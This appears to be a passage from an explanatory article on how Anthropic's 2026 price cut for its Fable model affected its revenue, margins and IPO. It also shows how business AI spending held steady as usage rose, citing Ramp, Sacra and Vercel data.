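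Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month. If Fable made up 13% of that, as it did of the Claude spending listed in Ramp's July figures, a 25% saving would have cost Anthropic roughly $180 million in September, less than a third of the $600 million. The real cost could easily be lower, because Anthropic's revenue includes subscriptions, which the cut didn't affect.

SaaStr calculates that Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second, and argues that price cuts explain more of the slowdown than summer holidays do. The $600 million is about 42% of that shortfall, so price cuts account for a substantial part of it, but less than half. SaaStr also points to the lower cost of Opus 5.5, but that model was available for only nine days of the quarter, and spending by the heaviest users had already dropped in August, before either model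 came out.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts more weight on the products, citing Fable's data retention, customers' dislike of recent Opus models and the strength of Astra. Mowshowitz also lists seasonal demand as a possible factor. Cheaper cache reads couldn't have fixed most of those problems.

Anthropic attributes its operating loss mainly to expensive short-term computing capacity. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic says its adjusted margin, which excludes those charges and stock-based pay, shrank largely because of the computing costs. But the price reductions weren't trivial. With another $600 million in revenue and the same costs, the adjusted margin would have been almost 18% instead of 15%. This is an upper limit because it assumes customers would have used just as much at the old prices.

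Anthropic warns in its prospectus that lower demand from its largest customers could hurt the business. According to the research firm Sacra, the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter. Sacra also puts net revenue retention at about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Growth that fast can hide the effect of one model's price cut on revenue.

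Kharazian still sees a long-term problem. He told Nolan in September that the price war was making it harder for both companies to profit from AI, and that investors who expected better models to sell for higher prices had misunderstood how technology markets normally develop.

Investors bought the shares anyway. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) listed 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each. The IPO was complete by 4 December, when Pejic published *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026). Pejic considers OpenAI the company in trouble, caught in a "down-round trap" where it may have to raise money at a lower valuation than before.

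### Whether customers' bills fell

A customer who used the same tokens paid less for Fable after 1 September. Businesses as a whole didn't reduce their AI spending, because they used more tokens as prices fell. In Ramp's data, spending was flat in August and September while usage kept rising, and spending reached a new high in October.

October's figures come very close to the break-even formula. The average price of a token fell by 21% in a month, so usage had to grow by 27% to keep spending level. Spending rose by 1.65%, which implies that usage grew by about 29%. (These figures cover all models, and the price and spending data may not cover exactly the same purchases.)

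The heaviest users followed a less regular path. This is what the median firm in Ramp's top 1% spent on AI:

| Month | Spending per employee |
|---|---|
| July | $9,873 |
| August | About $8,570 |
| September | $9,568 |
| October | About $10,200 |

The group is small, so its average varies a lot. Still, its spending fell in the month before Anthropic's cut and rose in the month after, the opposite of what the cut alone would have caused.

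Data from Vercel, a company whose gateway connects software to many different models, also show lower prices without lower spending. The average cost of a token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level by October, according to Woolf, while total spending increased, so the number of tokens must have more than doubled.

Averages like these exaggerate how much providers have cut their prices. Phillips reports that an index of token prices from the data company Silicon Data fell 54% from its peak in late May. Part of the drop came from businesses switching to cheaper models. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, says longer agent sessions also lower the average because they use more cached text. On Fable 5, the 50-turn job cost $1.80 per million tokens, counting every kind of token, and the 200-turn job cost $1.25. A customer who went from the shorter job to the longer one would pay 30% less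 per token but eight times as much in total.

Bills do seem to have fallen for engineering departments, where most coding agents are used. These departments made up 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and Kharazian reports that they spent less than at their summer peak even though they used more. Growth came from other departments, especially customer service, whose share of that spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects those departments to rely on faster, cheaper models rather than on Fable or Opus.
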